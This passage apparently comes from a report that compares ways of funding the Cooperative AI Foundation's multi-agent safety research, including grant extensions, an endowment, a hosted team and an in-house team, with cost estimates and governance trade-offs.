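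A more modest change would have been to add six months of bridging money to each grant. If CAIF's 17 published grants lasted two years on average, this would have added about USD 0.9 million to their total of USD 3.7 million. The £490,000 left over in 2024 would have covered two thirds of that. A postdoc could have used the extra time to finish the software, publish the results and apply for the next job. The extra money would have reduced the risk that work stopped when a grant ended, but it would not have helped researchers who needed a team of engineers.

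An endowed university centre would last longer, but it would tie up a lot of money. If an endowment pays out 4% a year, the USD 15 million that CAIF's donor originally pledged would provide USD 600,000 a year, enough for three or four experienced researchers at £139,000 a year each. Spending the full USD 15 million over five years would pay for about 17. An endowment makes sense if the field will need a few specialists for decades, which may happen if conflict between AI systems worsens as they become more capable. It makes less sense if the most important decisions will come within five years. The terms of the gift would also have to reserve the posts for work on this subject.

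A hosted team has its own researchers and agenda but uses another body's payroll and administration. Convergent does this for its research organisations, helping with recruitment, dealing with funders and sitting on their boards. An outside nonprofit can also support an existing university group. Open Philanthropy's *AI Funding for Individuals Work and Study Support* mentions USD 500,000 over two years for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at UC Berkeley. This arrangement would suit multi-agent safety because game theorists could keep their university posts while the nonprofit hired engineers to work with them. The team would depend on its host, though, and might have to move or close if the host changed its priorities.

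The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) already had its own researchers, so expanding its in-house research was probably the easiest option in 2024. It could have funded this with money it could not spend on good proposals, and its staff could have used what they learned from hundreds of applications to choose research questions. But grantmaking took up a lot of senior staff time, and CAIF acknowledged that this had significantly limited its other activities. A larger research team would have needed its time protected from grantmaking.

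A larger research team at CAIF would also have created a conflict of interest, because staff might judge outside proposals more harshly if they wanted the money for their own projects. The trustees could have reduced this problem by fixing the team's budget before each round of applications. Like CAIF's grantees, the team would have depended on one donor, and the trustees could not have changed that so easily.
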